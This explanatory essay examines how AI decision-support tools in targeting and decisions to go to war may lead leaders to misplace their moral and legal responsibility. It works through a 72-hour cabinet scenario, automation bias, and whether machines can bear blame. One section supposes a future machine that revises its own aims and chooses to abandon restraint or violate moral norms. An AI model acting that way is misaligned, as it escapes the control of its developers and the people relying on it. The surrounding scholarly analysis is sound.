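# Misplaced responsibility when AI advises on the use of force

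## What are AI decision-support tools, and what does it mean to be responsible for using force?

An AI decision-support tool is software that gives predictions, assessments or recommendations to a person, who then makes the final decision. Armed forces use these tools to sort intelligence, find targets, draft plans and estimate what an adversary will do next. Misplaced responsibility is the mistake of treating such a tool as if it bore some or all of a responsibility that stays with people or institutions. The political theorist Toni Erskine, who named this danger, is mainly concerned with decisions to go to war, but a commander who approves a single air strike can make the same mistake.

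*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces AI decision-support tools back to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees that people built by hand. With machine learning, developers instead train a system on many past examples, and it applies the statistical patterns in them to new data.

### Advising and acting

Unlike a decision-support tool, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets with no further human input once someone has activated it. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides targeting into four phases: setting objectives, drawing up target lists and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the results. Autonomous weapons are used only in the third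 phase. Decision-support tools are used in several, so an officer may give the order to fire based on a target list that software helped to write well before the mission began.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier may fire at once, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support tool kills nobody unless a person acts on it. But Blanchard and Bruun also warn that this difference blurs in practice, because the user may passively approve whatever the system recommends. An officer can be "in the loop", meaning that no attack follows without the officer's approval, and still have given the matter almost no thought. Responsibility is therefore harder to assign than it looks when a human makes the decision.

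Advisory tools also vary a good deal. Wood and colleagues describe a product from the company Primer that scans intercepted audio, filters out interference, translates Russian speech into English and summarises it. They contrast intelligence tools like this with tools that nominate targets, such as those Israel used in Gaza. Both kinds can make the same mistakes equally often, but they differ in how much human judgement remains between the output and somebody's death. Wood and colleagues worry that target nomination lets people offload the task with the most moral and legal weight.

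In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) want more attention paid to AI's role in deciding whether to go to war, as well as how to fight one already under way. Here too, AI could either act or advise. An automated response to a cyber attack, or a clash between unmanned submarines, could start a war that no one had chosen, whereas a decision-support tool would inform leaders who keep the final say. Erskine and Miller accept that AI now contributes to such decisions only indirectly, through the collection and analysis of intelligence, but they call a more direct role "imminent and inevitable". "Imminent" is plausible, given what armed forces are buying, but no one can know that such a role is inevitable.

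### Prediction and diagnosis

Tools built on machine learning do two basic jobs, diagnosis and prediction. Diagnosis turns ambiguous signs into an account of what is happening now. For example, fuel trucks, field hospitals and cancelled leave together indicate that an army is preparing to move. Prediction estimates what will happen next by matching the present case to patterns in past ones, much as a bank's software estimates whether a borrower will default. Each job informs the other. Many tools also recommend an action, which requires somebody to supply a ranking of outcomes from better to worse.

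Raven Sentry was a trial of using AI to predict insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. Between 2019 and 2021, intelligence officers in a US special forces unit worked with Silicon Valley contractors to train a neural network, a type of machine-learning model, on the history of insurgent violence there. The network found correlations between past attacks and open-source information such as weather data, social-media posts, news reports and commercial satellite images. The Economist reported in 2024 that the network could predict with 70% accuracy when and where attacks would occur and how many people they would kill.

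In 2023, Anshu Roy, chief executive of the American national-security consultancy Rhombus Power, and the retired general Stanley McChrystal wrote that the company's models had predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead. They said the models had also estimated the starting date almost exactly, about four weeks ahead. The models were trained on about ten years of data, starting just before Russia seized Crimea in 2014. They used information on weapons movements, suspicious payments, construction work and the tone of media reports.

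This is the company's own account, and The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* points out that McChrystal is an adviser to the company. A photo caption in The Star's *US intelligence agencies' embrace of generative AI* (2024) still states the claim as fact, with a figure of 80% certainty. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, are more careful and call the predictions "reportedly accurate". To check the claim, an outsider would need the dated forecasts, including those that did not come true. Raven Sentry can't safely be counted as another developer's success, because Gradient Consulting's *How America built an AI tool to predict Taliban attacks*, a notice by a consultant to Rhombus, credits Rhombus with building it.

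Even if the claim is true, a single correct prediction tells us little. A forecaster who says 80% should be wrong one time in five, so the whole record matters more. The New Republic has reported that Rhombus's main product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and that 25,000 of them, or 78%, were accurate. Whether that is impressive depends on what the predictions were about, since it is easy to predict correctly that a quiet border will stay quiet.

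Rare events make this worse. In a made-up example, 10 of 1,000 military build-ups end in an invasion. A tool raises the alarm in 8 of those 10 cases and raises false alarms in 99 of the other 990. It has classified 899 of the 1,000 build-ups correctly, so its maker can truthfully advertise about 90% accuracy. But only 8 of its 107 alarms were right, so a leader who hears the alarm and concludes that war is 90% likely is badly wrong, since the true figure is under 8%. Insurgent attacks in Afghanistan were common enough to give a model plenty to learn from, but invasions of one state by another are too rare for that.

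Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. They expected rapid change, and AI forecasting has since improved. But the two obstacles they named have more to do with geopolitics than with the software. There is little consistent data on rare events, and much depends on the decisions of individuals who may be impulsive or intent on deceiving others.

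### Language models in military planning

Militaries have quickly started adopting large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, alongside these pattern-finding tools. Erskine and Miller record that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI made deals in late 2024 that opened their models to American defence or security work. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Thunderforge, a planning system for the US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific, is meant to draft operations plans and play out rival courses of action against each other. Defense One (2025) reported that the Indo-Pacific command first used online AI tools in its Pacific Sentry exercise in spring 2025. In July 2026 soldiers tried out COA-GPT, an experimental program that generates and compares courses of action. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield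 planning* (2026) describes the program's aim as cutting planning time from days or hours to seconds.

The largest system in regular use is probably Maven, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. It grew from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 by September 2026, and the war with Iran took place between those dates (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Maven's users also work with language models. After a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon moved them off that company's model, Claude, and they have since tried ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A separate portal for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, offers a choice of models (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

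User numbers measure access to the tools but don't measure how much weight anyone gives to the advice. One official warned Vincent against overselling the department's progress, and said that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. None of this is evidence that a government has yet gone to war because a model advised it to.

### What "responsible" means

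Suppose a decision-support tool marks a house as a weapons store. A commander looks at the screen and approves a strike, which kills a family. The house held no weapons. Whether the commander is responsible may depend on which of at least four senses of the word is meant.

She helped to cause the deaths, which would not have happened without her approval. So did the pilot, the analyst who passed on the file, and the software. A machine can be called responsible in this causal sense, just as people call a faulty brake or an icy road responsible for a crash.

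Duty concerns what she had to do before the strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate from states to protect the victims of war, sets out the legal position in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*. People must judge the lawfulness of the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out, and they remain accountable for those judgements. They may use software to help, but the duty to comply with the law falls on them, not on the system. The commander's duty also does not depend on the outcome. If she had approved the strike without checking anything, she would have failed in her duty even if the house had been full of rockets.

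Blame comes afterwards and depends on what she knew, what she could have found out and how free she was to refuse. Suppose she studied the drone footage and asked for a second source, but the enemy had gone to great lengths to fake both. Then she did her duty and still caused the deaths, and few people would blame her. If she skipped the checks because the tool is usually right, most people probably would blame her, although how far a good record excuses trusting the tool is a hard question.

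Legal liability has its own rules, which determine whether a court or another body can punish a commander or make somebody pay. War crimes usually require some form of intent or knowledge, so a careless commander may deserve blame without having committed a crime. The commander's state may owe compensation even if no individual is guilty of anything.

Accountability, which people often confuse with blame, is the obligation to explain a decision to others who can judge it and impose consequences, such as a superior officer, an inquiry or a parliament. The commander whom the enemy deceived owes that explanation as much as the careless one does. Decision-support tools can make the explanation harder to give. Balakrishnan and colleagues remark that when human analysts do the work, their assessments are easy to explain and the chain of accountability is transparent. The ICRC warns that with machine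 learning, a user may find it difficult or even impossible to understand how the system got from its input to its output. The commander may then be able to report only that the house had a high score, which does little to explain the decision.

People sometimes confuse one sense of "responsible" with another. "The machine picked the target" may be true as a statement about causes, but a commander, or a minister defending her in parliament, misplaces responsibility by using it to answer who had to check the target or who is to blame. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever have duties or deserve blame. Even if one could, the fact that it helped to cause a death would not be enough to show that it had a duty or deserved blame.

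### Two bodies of law

Who holds the duty depends on which decision is being made, and international law has two separate sets of rules. Erskine calls these rules and the moral principles behind them "norms of restraint."

The law on the resort to force, or *jus ad bellum*, governs whether a state may use force at all. The core of this law is the United Nations Charter of 1945, which prohibits states from using force against one another except in self-defence or with UN authorisation (ICRC, 2017). Customary law adds that force in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. The main duties fall on states, and in practice on the leaders who decide for them. A state can have duties as a whole because it is an institutional agent, an organisation with its own procedures for deliberating and acting. Prediction matters because some states and lawyers argue that self-defence covers striking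 before an expected attack. Others reject this argument, and a government that relies on it must also rely on a forecast.

The law on the conduct of war, *jus in bello* or international humanitarian law, applies once fighting has begun. Attackers must aim only at military objectives, take constant care to spare civilians, and call off an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military gain. These rules also bind states, but commanders and soldiers apply them day to day, when they decide whether to attack a particular house at a particular time.

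Both sides in a war have the same duties under the law on its conduct, whoever started it. A practical reason, according to the ICRC, is that states at war never agree on which of them is the aggressor, so rules that depended on the answer would be less likely to be respected. A soldier in an invading army can therefore fight lawfully throughout a war that his government had no right to start, and a soldier defending his own country can commit war crimes. If a machine wrongly reports that an enemy is about to attack, and a president launches a war because of it, the president is responsible for the decision to go to war and the soldiers are responsible for how they fight.

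## What is the risk of misplaced responsibility?

A president who starts a war because of a machine's false alarm may not feel responsible for it. He may think that the machine made the decision, or that he and the machine made it together. Erskine (2024) warns about this misplaced responsibility in *AI and the future of IR* (international relations). People can misplace either the duty to make sure that a war is justified or the blame if it was not.

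Erskine has restated the claim several times. *AI and the future of IR* covers robotic guns and software that recommends targets, as well as governments deciding whether to fight. Her other 2024 article on the subject covers only the decision to go to war. In *Before Algorithmic Armageddon* (2024), the abstract of a talk she gave to the British International Studies Association, she warned that people may feel "displaced as the relevant decision makers" and abdicate their responsibilities to machines. In a 2025 policy report, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, she calls the idea that a tool can replace people as responsible agents a "reassuring illusion" and writes that a tool's guidance "neither redirects nor dilutes" the responsibility of a state's leaders, executive and legislature. The Australian National University, where she works, submitted the report's recommendations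 to the UN Secretary-General.

In January 2026, Erskine and Miller connected the risk to chatbots, which seem more human than earlier software. They suggested that leaders may credit a machine with agency partly because they want to be let "off the moral hook".

### The argument step by step

The argument has four parts:

1. A decision-support tool is not a moral agent. It cannot understand moral demands, reflect on them and act on them, so it cannot have duties or deserve blame.
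2. People who use such a tool tend to treat it as a moral agent, or to feel that it has displaced them as the ones who decide.
3. They then feel less bound by their own duties and less answerable for what follows.
4. So they show less restraint in using force, although nobody has rejected the rules that demand restraint.

The first premise is philosophical, and the next two are psychological claims that experiments can test. The last is a prediction about politics, which someone could doubt even if they accepted the first three.

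Even a tyrant is a moral agent, because he can understand what is morally required of him and do otherwise. Erskine uses "moral agents of restraint" for those who have some influence over the use of force and can be expected to hold back. They include soldiers, commanders, political leaders and most adult citizens of democracies, who can vote or march against a war. Most states and some organisations of states, such as NATO, also qualify. The G7 is not one, because it has no formal procedures for deciding and acting as one body.

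States and NATO are on that list, so the second and third premises have to cover institutions as well as individuals. Erskine sees no reason why an institution would be less prone than a person to defer to a computer. But she notes that most research has looked at people working alone, a few studies have looked at teams, and the effect on organisations needs more study.

The fourth premise describes an unusual way for a norm to weaken. In Erskine's account, ministers still quote the UN Charter and mean it, but they think the work of applying it has passed to something that can't do that work. Governments can also weaken a rule by arguing against it, or by breaking it openly and getting away with it, but in her account they do neither. In *AI and the future of IR*, she left open how far this might erode settled norms. The policy report says more firmly that the risk would contribute to their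 erosion if nobody dealt with it, but it offers no new evidence for the stronger wording.

It also isn't obvious why feeling less bound should lead to more force, rather than to mistakes in both directions. A government that relied on a machine's judgment would also do nothing when the machine gave a low probability of attack, and might fail to defend its own people. The best answer is probably that the law forbids force with few exceptions, and a government that wants to fight has to show that its case is one of them. Careless scrutiny therefore allows uses of force that careful scrutiny would have stopped. But this only leads to more wars if the tools raise many false alarms, or if leaders use them when they already want to fight. Tools whose forecasts were mostly reassuring might have the opposite effect.

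### A cabinet with 72 hours

In an imaginary case, twelve ministers meet at night. The head of intelligence tells them that a decision-support tool estimates an 80% chance that a neighbouring state will attack within 72 hours. The air force can destroy the neighbour's forward airfields before dawn, and the ministers have to decide whether to order the strike.

One way to misplace responsibility is to think that the machine has replaced the people. The defence minister might say, "The system has made the call. All we're doing is acting on it." He is describing the cabinet as if it only passed the software's decision on to the air force. Erskine describes the same attitude in a weapon operator who comes to see herself as "the obedient recipient of instructions", and compares it to the old plea of soldiers that they were following orders. The plea fails for an even simpler reason in the minister's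 case, because he received an estimate, not an order.

The foreign minister might make a softer version of the mistake: "The agencies, the system and all of us came to this together. If it turns out wrong, it won't be any one person's fault." She admits some responsibility but thinks her part is smaller because the machine carries some of it. But a machine can't hold any responsibility. Because this version sounds reasonable, even modest, it may be the more common of the two among politicians, who know that they are the ones voting.

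A prime minister who kept the whole responsibility might say, "This is a forecast. If we bomb those airfields and no attack was coming, we will have started a war, and I will have to tell the country that I chose to. What would we expect to see if the forecast were wrong?" She may still order the strike. But unlike her colleagues, she treats the number as evidence for a decision that is still hers to make, so she has a reason to ask that question.

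The checks the ministers go on to make are better evidence of where they think the responsibility lies than what they say in the meeting. The defence minister might talk as if only passing on advice and still lie awake over the decision for a month, and the prime minister might have rehearsed her remarks for the minutes.

In her case against the foreign minister, Erskine borrows an observation from Michael Barnett, who wrote about the United Nations and the genocide in Rwanda. He complained that guilty parties point to so many others at fault that their own culpability shrinks to "a meaningless fraction". By that reasoning, each of the twelve ministers would bear a twelfth of the blame for a wrongful war, or a thirteenth if the machine counted too. Erskine objects to counting the machine, because it isn't a moral agent, and to dividing the blame at all. She argues that when several agents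 deliberately act together towards a common goal, each is responsible for the outcome they contribute to, and nobody's burden is lighter because others helped. If two men push an occupied car off a cliff, for example, each is fully guilty of murder. So even a minister who sincerely believed the machine was a fellow moral agent should not conclude that its involvement reduced her own responsibility.

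This is easier to accept for blame than for duty, because colleagues have to divide duties to get much done. A prime minister need not count tanks in satellite photographs if a competent agency has counted them. But she must make sure that someone competent did the counting, and she must judge for herself whether the result justifies a war. An AI tool can do much of the counting. The risk is that ministers will think it has also made the judgment for them.

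Some current vocabulary makes that slip easy. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy brief from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, describes "distributed agency" between humans and machines. Agency here means the ability to make choices and act. The phrase is a sensible enough description of how a decision comes about, since the forecast did shape what the ministers talked about and which options they considered. But a minister could easily take "distributed agency" to mean "distributed responsibility", and the second doesn't follow from the first.

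The cabinet can use the tool and still keep responsibility. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, agrees with Erskine that the humans who decide on force remain responsible, but adds that refusing to use AI can also be wrong if using it could reasonably have spared civilians or protected friendly troops. A prime minister who switched off a good warning system to keep her conscience clear would be answerable for an attack she then failed to foresee. Erskine goes further in thinking that others may expect more of people when a tool helps them foresee and decide. On her view, a cabinet with the forecast has more to answer for than one that had to guess, although the defence minister hoped it would have less.

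### Machines that might one day qualify

Everything so far concerns existing tools, which Erskine says are not moral agents. She also describes a speculative case in which a machine one day becomes a moral agent and people wrongly assume that it will behave like a conscientious human being.

A future cabinet might take advice from a machine that could reflect on its reasons and act on them. Such a machine would be the kind of thing that can have a duty of restraint. But human restraint in war depends on more than the ability to reason. People know what pain is. They can feel for an enemy, they care what others think of them, and they hope that an enemy they spare will spare them in return. Erskine expects a machine agent to have none of these motives. States don't feel pain either, but the people who make them up do, so states can still benefit from each other's restraint. Erskine grants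 that a machine without emotions might also lack the hatred that leads to atrocities.

Her description of this future agent is a guess, as she more or less admits. It could be wrong about social expectations in particular, because a system trained on enormous amounts of human writing may absorb many of them. She is still right to caution more generally that showing something can have duties does not show that it will carry them out. States, for example, can have duties and sometimes fail to carry them out.

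The present error matters more for now. It doesn't depend on any forecast about technology, because people can make it with a very simple tool.

### Why a leader might make the mistake

Erskine and others propose several causes, and they work in different ways.

The best known is automation bias. Erskine takes her definition from Mary Cummings, an engineer and former fighter pilot, who wrote in 2006 about the design of decision-support tools. Once people accept a computer's answer as correct, they tend to disregard contrary information or not look for it. In the cabinet, ministers would see the figure of 0.8 before their discussion began, take it as their starting point and ask how soon the air force could be ready. Nobody would ask for the embassy's cable reporting that half the neighbour's conscripts had gone home for the harvest.

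Automation bias is a failure to check, though, and people can check badly while feeling entirely responsible. Someone who trusts a faulty calculator when filling in a tax return still feels responsible for the return. Automation bias therefore can't establish the third premise on its own. It explains why a cabinet might believe a bad forecast, but not why its members would feel less responsible for acting on it.

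Cummings's idea of a moral buffer comes closer. A moral buffer is an automated interface that stands between a person and the effects of their actions. Cummings writes that users begin to see the system behind the interface as "an independent agent capable of wilful action". They can then think of their own action as the system's, and the interface lets them distance themselves from it ethically. The ministers would see a map with red arrows and a coloured bar marked 0.8, but not the mechanics asleep at the airfield.

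Leaders ordered wars from a safe distance long before computers, and Filler treats growing distance from harm as an old trend. A paper map hides the mechanics of war as well as a decision-support tool does. If the tool adds something new, it must be that the distant leader can regard it as the decider, whereas nobody ever thought a map had chosen a war.

A language model's report to the cabinet might use human-seeming language, such as "Having weighed the alternatives, I recommend a limited strike." A human adviser who wrote that would mean that he had thought about the consequences and was willing to stand behind his conclusion. The ministers may read the model's sentence the same way and infer that the moral thinking has already been done. Erskine and Miller fear that leaders will take such outputs for "truth-seeking, reasoned, and even ethically deliberated judgments", and so be more willing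 to defer to them. In the policy report, the engineers Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams add that human-like descriptions of AI make people forget how much other people shape it through its design, training and the limits on its use.

Erskine and Miller support this by saying that language models only predict which symbol comes next and "always make things up", sometimes in a way that happens to match reality. This undersells the models, and it isn't needed for the argument. A model might reason very well about troop movements and still be unable to bear responsibility for a war. Users may be more tempted to defer to a model that is usually right, because they get out of the habit of disagreeing with it.

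Opacity is another proposed cause. The prime minister may find that no one in the building can explain how the tool reached 0.8, just as the commander can report only that a house had a high score. She then has no reasons to examine and can only accept or reject the number. Erskine thinks that people are more likely to blindly accept outputs they can neither interpret nor audit, and that users who don't understand how a decision was made may feel removed from it. The first claim seems weaker than the second, because opacity can also make people suspicious, and many politicians would refuse to go to war over a number that nobody could explain to them.

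The ministers might be less careful when they are short of time. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania warns that commanders who work with AI under time pressure may defer to it more and more, until they have in effect given up the decision. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* raises a related worry about recommendations that arrive faster than people can question them. In the cabinet's case, the forecast itself sets the deadline. If it predicts that the neighbour will attack within 72 hours, the ministers have less than 72 hours to check it. A more alarming forecast leaves them less time to check, which makes it more tempting to assume that somebody already has.

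The last cause is that people often want to be rid of responsibility, so they can misplace it without misunderstanding anything. Erskine writes that saying another agent is answerable eases the "weight" of responsibility, and that people do this to reassure themselves as well as to persuade others. Her example from international politics is the habit of saying that "the international community" must act, when no such body exists that could decide anything. A cabinet about to kill several hundred people can more convincingly shift responsibility to a machine that gave it a number, because the machine is present, contributed something to the decision, and will not object.

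Which of these causes is strongest matters in practice, because a good briefing might correct a minister who is confused about what the tool is but could fail to change the mind of one who finds the confusion comfortable. A third kind of minister knows exactly where the responsibility lies but expects to be able to blame the machine later. He may still be readier to bomb the airfields than he would have been without a scapegoat, so the wars that worry Erskine could come about without anybody believing the illusion.

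### When something else has gone wrong

Suppose the cabinet orders the strike. Several hundred people die, the neighbour retaliates, and a war follows. Later it emerges that the neighbour's army had been on exercise and was due to go home that weekend. Misplaced responsibility is only one thing that may have gone wrong, and writers on military AI have names for several of the others.

An inquiry might find that the ministers questioned the forecast as hard as anyone could have, that the developers tested the tool properly, and that no one could have foreseen the error. It would then seem that somebody ought to answer for the deaths, yet nobody would meet the conditions for blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and they disagree about whether real cases exist. Misplaced responsibility is different because someone is responsible but thinks that the responsibility lies elsewhere.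 The defence minister might well misplace his own responsibility by claiming that there was a gap when there wasn't one. But if the ministers did all that anyone could ask of them, they are right to think themselves blameless and Erskine's diagnosis doesn't fit them, though they would still owe the public an explanation.

The inquiry might instead blame a junior analyst whose job was to click "confirm" before the forecast went up to the cabinet. She had four minutes and no access to the underlying data. She loses her career, while the ministers and the people who built the tool keep theirs. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, and so protect the technology's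 reputation, even if that human had little control over what happened.

In a moral crumple zone, a person gets too much blame, whereas Erskine worries that people will get too little. Both can happen in the same affair. The prime minister might say on television that the system failed, and a week later her office might find that there was a human in the loop, whose name was on the log. A remedy for one problem could make the other worse. A rule that "a human is always responsible" would stop people from blaming the machine, but unless it says which human, the blame may pass down the ranks to the analyst.

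Erskine describes a different danger, which she calls predicted permissibility. In the policy report she defines it as the risk that tools insert "unwarranted certainty and singularity" into complicated judgements about whether a war would be allowed. The certainty comes from treating an estimate as a fact. Ministers hear 0.8 as "they are going to attack", and from then on they discuss how to respond. The singularity comes from having only one answer, which makes ministers less likely to consider other explanations of the same troop movements, such as an exercise or a bluff.

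Even if the figure is exactly right, it isn't enough to decide whether to strike. If the cabinet holds off, there is a one-in-five chance that the next three days pass without an attack, whereas a strike would certainly start the fighting tonight. The cabinet also needs to know whether a public warning or a call-up of reserves would deter the neighbour, and whether striking first would do less harm than waiting behind good defences, and it can't learn either from the probability of an attack.

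The figure also depends on what the developers counted as an attack. Whoever labelled the training data, perhaps years earlier, had to decide whether a border skirmish or a cyber attack on the power grid qualified. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that design choices made in peacetime build legal interpretations and value judgements into military software and its interfaces. The ministers could be partly applying a contractor's definition of an attack while believing they were applying the law of self-defence.

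Renic, a scholar of the ethics of war, examines two principles from the just war tradition, the long line of moral thought about when war is justified. One concerns whether a war has a reasonable prospect of success, and the other how likely a use of force is to escalate. Both seem well suited to this kind of software because they appear to call for a probability. Renic thinks the hope of getting good answers from AI is largely misplaced, because no one can escape the limits to foresight in war. This may be too gloomy about forecasting in general, where a modest improvement is still worth having, but it is a fair warning about relying on one estimate for a particular decision.

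Predicted permissibility and misplaced responsibility can each occur without the other. The prime minister who said that the choice was hers might take full responsibility for it and still wrongly conclude that 0.8 made the strike lawful. The defence minister, by contrast, might suspect that the legal case was weak and vote for the strike anyway, because he thought that the lawfulness of the war was no longer his responsibility.

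More advice might help with one of these dangers. Erskine and Miller point out that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and each may build its own AI tools, so a leader could face several conflicting recommendations in a crisis. They expect this to make deference and opacity worse. But if one tool gives 0.8 and another gives 0.3, the ministers can't simply follow the machine's recommendation, and they have to notice that they are choosing.

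The last of the neighbouring dangers is what Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis call institutional atrophy, in which a state that relies on AI throughout its decision-making loses, over years, the ability to learn from what it has done. They mean the kind of learning Britain attempted after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A public inquiry examined the records, found in 2016 that the government had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful options, and set out lessons for later governments. As Erskine and Miller summarise the argument, a state that becomes worse at learning also becomes less responsive to outside criticism, and so less likely to take in the norms that limit the use of force.

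An inquiry into the cabinet's strike would find the figure of 0.8 in the minutes and might not get much further. Investigators could not question the tool about the reasons for that figure the way they could question a retired official. By then the ministry might have cut the time allowed for checking forecasts, since the checks had seldom changed anything, and the officials who did the checking would have moved on. A tool trained on past crises would also steer the next cabinet towards whatever earlier cabinets had done. Even if all twelve ministers accepted the blame in full and resigned, their successors could make the same mistake because no one had been able to identify it.

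## Can a machine adviser bear any of the responsibility?

Erskine's first premise is that a decision-support tool is not a moral agent. Most people would agree, but for different reasons. Only some of those reasons depend on how well the tool can think, and those get weaker as the tools improve.

### What Erskine asks of a moral agent

For Erskine, a moral agent must be able to deliberate, understand the likely results of its actions, evaluate its own reasons and act accordingly. Small children do things on purpose but can't yet do all of this, so nobody blames a three-year-old as they would an adult. Adults can do it, though often badly. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, Erskine points out that people count as moral agents even though their rationality, knowledge and independence are limited. It would therefore be odd to demand perfection of a machine.

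Erskine doesn't require consciousness or feelings either. States have neither, and she counts most of them as moral agents. In her view, an organisation qualifies if it has an identity beyond that of its members, persists over time and has a conception of itself as a unit. It also needs a way to carry out its decisions, and a procedure for making and re-examining them that can commit it to something its members did not individually want. For example, twelve ministers might each prefer a different response to a border incident, and the state could still be committed to a response that none of them preferred. People already blame states for wars of aggression, and Erskine thinks they are right to, since only an organisation can wage war. If states can have duties without having feelings, a machine's lack of feelings doesn't disqualify it.

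Erskine argues that today's machines can't bear responsibility because they lack "reflexive autonomy", the ability to examine and revise the aims that guide them. The US Navy describes its Phalanx defence system as working "autonomously" because it can find, track and engage a target without help, but it can't evaluate whether it should. A machine with reflexive autonomy could evaluate and change its own programming, and could choose to do otherwise for reasons of its own. Until machines can do this, Erskine says, their plans and preferences remain those of their engineers, programmers and operators. Reflexive autonomy is different from freedom from coercion. A soldier forced at gunpoint to shoot a civilian is still a moral agent, but has a good excuse. The Phalanx can't sensibly be blamed at all, because it isn't a moral agent.

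The comparison with states doesn't fully support Erskine's argument. A state has no feelings of its own, but it deliberates through people who have them, so it isn't a clean example of an unfeeling moral agent. Some writers also doubt that groups are agents at all. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts the idea of group agency with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals come to act together. Collins (2014), in *Are 'Coalitions of the Willing' Moral Agents?*, would count more groups as moral agents than Erskine does, and rejects Erskine's view that a temporary military coalition cannot be one. Since philosophers still disagree about which groups are moral agents, they are unlikely to agree soon about whether software can be one.

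Reflexive autonomy may be a stricter requirement than any we place on people. People don't choose the upbringing that forms their conscience, and they revise some of their aims in light of others they haven't revised. If Erskine means only that a machine must be able to question its instructions and change course for good reasons, some current models may be closer to qualifying than she allows. If she means that its aims must owe nothing to its makers, most people would fail a similar test. She presumably means something in between, but she doesn't say exactly what.

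A machine that could revise its own aims could decide to stop caring about avoiding a war, and Erskine says that this kind of autonomy includes the possibility of choosing to violate moral norms. A sensible defence ministry would instead want an adviser whose aims stayed as its developers set them, but that kind of adviser fails her test. So progress in AI may give governments much better advice without bringing them any closer to advisers that share their responsibility.

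### Do language models deliberate?

Erskine and Miller reach the same conclusion with a shorter argument. They write that language models may appear to deliberate, exercise judgement and reflect critically on themselves, but "they possess none of these capacities", because the models only predict the next symbol.

This is hard to reconcile with what models were doing by late 2026. They had proved conjectures that had long been open, and they could work as agents for long periods with little supervision, for example on large computer programs.

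A model that matched reality only occasionally and by chance would not get every step of a long proof right. "It predicts the next symbol" describes how a model produces text but leaves open what the model has to work out to predict well, just as a description of neurons firing leaves open whether a person is thinking. A system that tries an approach, finds the flaw in it and tries another is deliberating about something, in any ordinary sense of the word.

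A system that succeeds at mathematics and programming may still be unable to deliberate about a war. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, and a programmer can run the program to see if it works, but a cabinet that bombs an airfield never finds out for certain what the neighbouring country would have done otherwise. Success on problems with checkable answers is weaker evidence of ability on problems without them. Erskine and Miller may therefore be right to warn leaders against deferring to these models, even though their reason is poor.

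Suppose, though, that a model could reason about war as well as the best official in the ministry, and that the cabinet with 72 hours to decide had ordered the strike on the model's advice, then discovered that no attack was coming. If an inquiry asked for an account of the advice, the model might explain its forecast more fully than any official could, accept that it gave too little weight to the embassy's cable, and apologise. That would be useful, but accountability also requires consequences, and it is hard to say what would count as a consequence for a model. It would lose nothing by apologising, and could probably write a good defence of its advice if asked for that instead.

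It's also unclear who or what would be apologising. The inquiry might be questioning the trained model, the copy that ran in the ministry that night, or a product that has changed since the cabinet used it. When the Pentagon moved its users off Anthropic's model Claude after a contract dispute, no commander's duties changed. If Claude had been carrying part of those duties, somebody would have had to decide what happened to that part when the contract ended. The answer is much clearer with a state, which is still the same state when it pays compensation for a war, even if the ministers who started the war are dead.

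Being answerable, accepting blame and making amends are separate from reasoning well, so better reasoning does not produce them. Only this part of the first premise holds, and it is a weaker claim than that machines can't think. It might not always hold, because a legislature could give an AI system a fixed identity, a permanent record and money of its own to lose, but no existing decision-support tool has that standing.

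### Must a responsible machine be able to suffer?

In *Killer robots*, a 2007 article about autonomous weapons, the philosopher Robert Sparrow tests whether a machine could be responsible for a war crime by asking whether it could be punished. The argument is part of his case that such weapons may leave no one responsible. He reasons that to hold someone responsible is to say that it is appropriate to blame or praise them, and so to punish or reward them. It must therefore at least be conceivable to punish them, and on the most plausible accounts, punishment has to make whoever receives it suffer.

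Sparrow considers punishing a robot by docking its wages, restraining it, giving it electric shocks or destroying it, but argues that none of these would be punishment unless the machine really suffered. A bereaved relative would not be satisfied to hear that it had gone without oil. The suffering would have to matter so much that, if the machine turned out to be innocent, we would feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation. Tactical knowledge, even far beyond any human's, would not be enough to meet this condition. A machine that did meet it would be a moral person, and its destruction in battle would be as great a loss as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to war.

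Unlike the complaint about symbols, this argument does not weaken as models improve. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, regards Sparrow's version as the fullest statement of the objection that such a machine leaves nobody to punish. The objection is also attractive because it matches how people feel. Hardly anyone would think justice had been done if a government announced that it had deleted the software.

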